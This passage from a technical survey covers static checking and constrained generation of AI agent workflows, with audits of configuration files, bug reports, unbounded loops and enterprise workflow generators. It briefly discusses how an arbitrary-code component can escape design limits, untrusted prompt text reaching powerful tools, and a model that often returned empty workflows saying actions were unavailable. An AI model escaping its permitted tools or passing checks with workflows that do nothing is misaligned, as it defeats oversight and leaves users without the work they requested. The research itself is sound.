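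A role prompt has more influence if the component can use tools. For example, the prompt can lead a reasoner with email access to send messages even if the design graph has no step for sending them. The list of components limits what such a system can do only if it also specifies which tools each component may use and the software enforces those permissions.

A component that runs arbitrary code removes most of what remains. Suppose the library includes `RunPython`, which takes a program as text:

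```
RunPython("while True: ask_model(question)")
```

This is one listed component with a valid argument, and in Liu's calculus it can have the type `Str → Str`. It calls a model that appears nowhere in the design, and it never stops. The termination theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that every tool returns. The program could also assemble a second agent system from components that the library doesn't contain. Lean4Agent has a related difficulty with steps that call another workflow, because its type definitions treat their behaviour as impossible to determine before the run.

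The software that runs the design can restore some of the guarantees. A time limit makes the component stop, and a sandbox without network access keeps it from calling other models. A mask on the design text can't supply either of these. Another option is to replace Python with a restricted language like sLua. If a model writes the script while the system is running, the script needs its own mask, because it doesn't exist yet when the design is finished.

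## Audits of agent projects and production workflows

Most of the audits here cover public repositories and bug trackers, and most of the projects involved were written without constrained decoding. Companies rarely publish the workflows they run, and a public repository may hold an abandoned experiment, so the rates below are not failure rates of deployed systems.

### 835 configuration files

Liu applied the rules of the agent calculus to configuration files from GitHub. A crawl of 2,225 files yielded 835 valid agent configurations in six formats. The checker found at least one error in 786 of them, or 94.1%, and Liu calls these files structurally incomplete. Some files have more than one error:

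| Error | Files |
|---|---|
| No tool that ends the agent's loop | 483 |
| Empty system prompt (the model's standing instructions) | 282 |
| No model named | 51 |
| Faulty step limit | 1 |

Far fewer than 94.1% of these agents are likely to fail. More than half of the files, 441, belong to CrewAI, whose users define tools in Python, so tools are normally missing from those files. A later version of the checker checked for other ways an agent could stop. Of the 483 files without a terminating tool, 300 use frameworks that end the loop themselves and 95 set a maximum number of rounds. The remaining 88, about 11% of all the files, have no visible way to stop.

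Liu also sampled 50 errors from files outside CrewAI and searched each repository for the missing field. In 27 cases, the field was missing from the whole repository. In the other 23, Python code or an environment variable supplied it, so the checker's precision on this sample was only 54%. Most of the false alarms involved prompts. The checker reported 28 prompts as empty, but 17 of them were elsewhere in the project.

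A second program that also read the Python code cleared 22 of the 23 false alarms, which raised precision from 54% to 96%. On a larger sample of 175, reading the code raised precision from 51% to 100%, though it also cleared one genuine fault. For the CrewAI part of that sample, Liu relied on knowledge of how the framework works instead of inspecting each file. The sample of 50 includes 14 errors about step limits, but the survey's table lists only one, so the 54% may not apply to the same set of errors as the 94.1%.

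The checker's rules work when the whole design is in one file. Liu introduced 42 faults, such as a deleted model name, into ten working configurations, and the checker found all of them.

### When the file is only part of the design

One of the CrewAI files, slightly shortened, reads:

```
role: "Senior Research Analyst"
goal: "Produce comprehensive research reports"
tools: []
```

A mask based on Liu's original rule would keep the list of tools open until the model added one called `terminate`. CrewAI ends its loops in Python, so this entry would be useless at best and could refer to a tool that doesn't exist. A looser mask would accept an empty list, even in a framework that needs the tool. Neither mask can be right for every project, because the file doesn't show whether the framework needs `terminate`.

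The constrainer could get that information by reading the code first and adding the tools and prompts it finds to its table of names, much as Zhang and colleagues' system takes column names from a database schema. If the model writes both the code and the configuration file, it has to write the code first, or the file will refer to things that don't exist yet. The alternative is a notation that contains the whole design, like Singh and colleagues' one-line notation.

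Some connections appear only in code. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) recovered such connections from 5,399 agent programs. In the paper's example, a research agent has only a web search tool, but a line of Python lets it hand the task to another agent that can send email. A constraint on the research agent's own tools would not cover the second agent's email tool. The paper also reports 238 places in the programs where untrusted text in a prompt could influence a powerful tool.

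### A dead end in an email workflow

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of split files by extracting the graph from the objects the code builds. The program supports four frameworks. LangGraph already stores nodes and edges. For CrewAI, the program creates a node for each task and derives the edges from the task order. For AutoGen, it uses the rules about which agent may speak next, and for Google's ADK, it flattens a tree of nested agents. It adds start and end nodes where a framework has none.

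One of their examples sorts incoming email. A developer has added a step that drafts replies to normal messages but forgotten to connect it to the step that sends them:

```
start ──> classify ──> router ──┬─> urgent_handler ──> send ──> end
                                └─> normal_handler ──> draft_response
```

Urgent replies go out, while normal ones stop at `draft_response` without an error. A test that used only urgent messages would miss this. Agentproof finds it without running anything:

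1. A search forward from `start` reaches all eight nodes. The end is reachable, so this check passes.
2. A search backward from `end` reaches `send`, `urgent_handler`, `router`, `classify` and `start`.
3. `normal_handler` and `draft_response` are in the first set but not the second, so a message that gets there can never reach the end.
4. Another check looks for nodes with no outgoing edge and finds `draft_response`. The program reports the path from `start` to this node so that the developer can see where messages get stuck.

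The backward search also finds loops with no exit, even though every node in them has an outgoing edge. Three other checks test whether a router's edges are conditional, whether tool steps name their tools, and whether the workflow includes human approval. *Agentproof* lists unreachable nodes among the faults it detects, but its formal rules test only whether the exits are reachable. A step with an edge to `send` but no incoming edge would therefore pass.

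A constrainer could prevent the dead end by blocking the end of the list of edges while any node lacks a route to `end`. The model would then have to connect `draft_response` to something. If it chose `end` instead of `send`, every structural check would pass, but normal messages would still get no reply.

Agentproof can also check rules about order, such as "after `draft_email`, `human_review` must follow before the next draft". It turns each rule into a small finite-state machine and searches every reachable combination of a node and a machine state. In one workflow, this search found a missing review that ten simulated runs had not.

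Xavier and colleagues wrote the 18 test workflows themselves and deliberately included typical faults. Five have structural defects and ten lack human approval, though approval is arguably unnecessary in some of the ten. These counts show what the program can detect, and Xavier and colleagues state that the counts are not estimates of how common the faults are. In LangGraph, the program recognises human steps by the word "human" in their names, so it would miss an approval step called `sign_off`.

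### Faults that the graph's shape does not show

Bug reports are better evidence of which faults occur in practice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, collected 861 reports from the issue trackers of 13 agent frameworks and classified 783 as workflow bugs. They describe six categories. The last column shows what a constrainer would need to know to prevent each example:

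| Category | Example | Needed by a constrainer |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled or runaway workflow | no edge leads to a step | all edges, before the design may end |
| Broken data handoff | no later step accepts a message's type | the types each component accepts |
| Misrouted dispatch | a route to `researcher_tool_node`, when the step's name is `researcher_tools` | the declared names |
| Corrupted shared state | parallel steps overwrite each other's results | how each variable merges parallel writes |
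| Unwired subflow | a nested workflow lacks a required input | the nested workflow's inputs |
| Role or interrupt violation | a request for approval comes before there is anything to approve | each component's role and the order of steps |

About a quarter of the bugs are structural, which means they are visible from the nodes and edges alone. The share ranges from 16% for Microsoft's Agent Framework to 49% for Haystack. The other three quarters depend on how individual steps behave. For example, if the five reasoners all write to a variable called `result` and the design has no rule for merging parallel writes, the voter might receive only one answer, even though the graph still shows five reasoners and a voter. Chen and colleagues report a LangGraph bug of this kind, in which one write silently replaced another.

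A constrainer that tracks only nodes and edges could therefore prevent at most about a quarter of these bugs. One that also had rules for how components behave could prevent more. Chen and colleagues built a checker with such rules, and on 135 buggy workflows it found 84% of the bugs, including 46 that structural checks alone missed. It checks finished workflows, but a constrainer would have to apply the same rules to unfinished ones.

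The sample favours static checks because Chen and colleagues counted a report as a workflow bug only if the fault was visible in the workflow as written, and they excluded reports about the quality of a model's output. The share of all agent failures that better design rules could prevent must therefore be lower than the share of these 783 bugs.

### Loops that only the model can end

Chen and colleagues also describe a research workflow that cost $47,000, when a run with a proper limit should have cost less than $50. Its `analyze` step passed control to `verify`, and `verify` always passed it back. No edge led out of the loop, so a backward search from the end would have found the fault.

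Many dangerous loops do have an exit. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, give an example from bisheng, an open-source project that lets a model search the web:

```
start ──> call model ──no search requested──> end
            ^    │
            │    └──search requested──> add messages to history
            │                                   │
            └───────────────────────────────────┘
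```

Every node in this graph is reachable and has a route to `end`, so the graph would pass Agentproof's reachability and dead-end checks. But the program reaches `end` only when the model stops requesting searches, and nothing guarantees that it will. The code has no limit on rounds or time.

Each round also makes the next one's input longer, because the program resends the whole history to the model. If every round adds as much text as the original prompt, the total input after $n$ rounds is $n(n+1)/2$ times the length of that prompt. Ten rounds use as much input as 55 first calls, and 100 rounds use as much as 5,050.

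A limit in the wrong place doesn't help. An agent may be limited to ten turns, while an outer loop restarts it whenever a validator rejects its answer. Each run is then bounded, but the number of runs is not. Hou and colleagues therefore check whether a limit covers the whole repeated path. They analysed 6,549 Python projects with at least one GitHub star, leaving out tutorials and the frameworks themselves. Their program reported 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects:

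| Kind of loop | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 |
| Cycles in a workflow graph | 9 |
| Messages that trigger the agent again | 7 |
| Other | 5 |

Of the 68 loops, 65 could run up costs and tie up the model service, 19 could fill the model's context window, and five could exhaust the quota of an outside tool. Hou and colleagues inferred these effects from the code, not from actual bills or outages.

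The 47 projects are 0.7% of the sample, whereas Liu's checker found no way to stop in about 11% of configuration files. The two studies counted different things, and part of the gap is probably because Hou and colleagues read the code and accepted a framework's default limit as a bound. Their count is also too low, since a review of alerts from two other methods found seven loops that their program had missed.

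A notation can require a numeric limit on every loop, as `Debate[2]` does. Five outer rounds with at most ten turns each would then run for at most 50 turns. This rule would cover the 14 conversations between agents and probably most of the cycles in workflow graphs. It would not cover the loop in bisheng, because that loop is inside the code that calls the model, and a design would show that code as a single component. Liu's termination theorem doesn't cover a call that may never return, so the component's own code, or the software that runs it, has to set the limit.

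### An ELSE without an IF

People usually fix a file that won't load before they publish it, so public repositories probably contain fewer plain syntax errors than models produce. Companies that sell workflow generators can count the errors in a model's direct output. Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* for a product of the software company ServiceNow, in which a model first writes an outline of the workflow as JSON and then fills in each step's inputs.

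On 108 requests from expert users, 17.3% of GPT-4o's workflows and 12% of Llama 3.3 70B's had structural errors, such as an `ELSE` without an `IF`. Both models are old now, so these rates are out of date. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored almost the same on similarity to the expected workflows, but GPT-4o scored well below Gemini when Marquez Ayala and colleagues gave broken workflows a score of zero.

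A context-free grammar could have prevented the stray `ELSE`. The product's rule that every step must exist in the customer's own installation is harder to put in a fixed grammar. Customers can add steps, so the constrainer would need a different list of step names for each customer.

A small model trained on workflows produced the best results overall but did worse than GPT-4o and Gemini on loops. It often left out the step that looks up the records for a loop to process. A grammar could require such a step before every loop, but it could not specify which records to look up.

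### Valid workflows that do nothing

IBM's Concert Workflows checks and repairs a workflow after a language model has written it. Users automate IT tasks, such as closing a network port, by joining ready-made action blocks. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program checks that every block exists and that its inputs have the right types. If the program finds errors, a model writes a patch that changes only the faulty parts. By default, the platform allows two rounds of repair.

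The first version of the system wrote the whole workflow in one call. The second starts with a plan, then writes the variables, the top-level blocks and the nested blocks in separate steps, and lets an ordinary program fix simple errors before it asks for a patch. Wrenn and colleagues tested both versions with six models on 29 real requests, eight times each. A workflow counted as sound if it fitted the schema and displayed correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether sound workflows did what the user had asked:

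| Model | Sound, first version (%) | Sound, second version (%) | Requests satisfied, second version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.8 | 90.5 | 55.2 |
| Mistral Medium | 39.2 | 96.1 | 44.8 |
| Mistral Small | 33.2 | 95.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.0 | 74.1 | 34.5 |
| Granite 4 Small | 31.5 | 84.1 | 17.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.8 | 97.8 | 6.9 |

With Mistral Small, most of the improvement in soundness came from producing a workflow at all, rather than from better-formed output. The first version produced a workflow in only 83 of 232 runs, but 77 of those were sound. The second version produced one in 229 runs, of which 222 were sound. A mask on the JSON would not necessarily have increased the number of workflows produced. The second version also retrieves more examples and documentation, so the separate writing steps may not account for all of the improvement.

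In the second version, 87% to 98% of each model's workflows were sound, so a mask could do little more than reduce the number of repairs. The models had more trouble satisfying the requests. The best model satisfied 16 of the 29, and Wrenn and colleagues conclude that people still need to review workflows before running them.

gpt-oss-120b wrote the most sound workflows but satisfied only two requests. It often wrote a workflow containing only a comment that the necessary actions were unavailable, which fits the schema and displays correctly but does nothing.

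A grammar could ban these workflows by requiring at least one action block. But when the library lacks the necessary action, the mask would force the model to use an unsuitable one. If somebody asked for a security patch and the library had no block for patching, the model might write a workflow that restarts the server instead. The notation therefore needs a separate, legal way to report that a request can't be met, so that the platform can tell the user and not count the report as a finished workflow.
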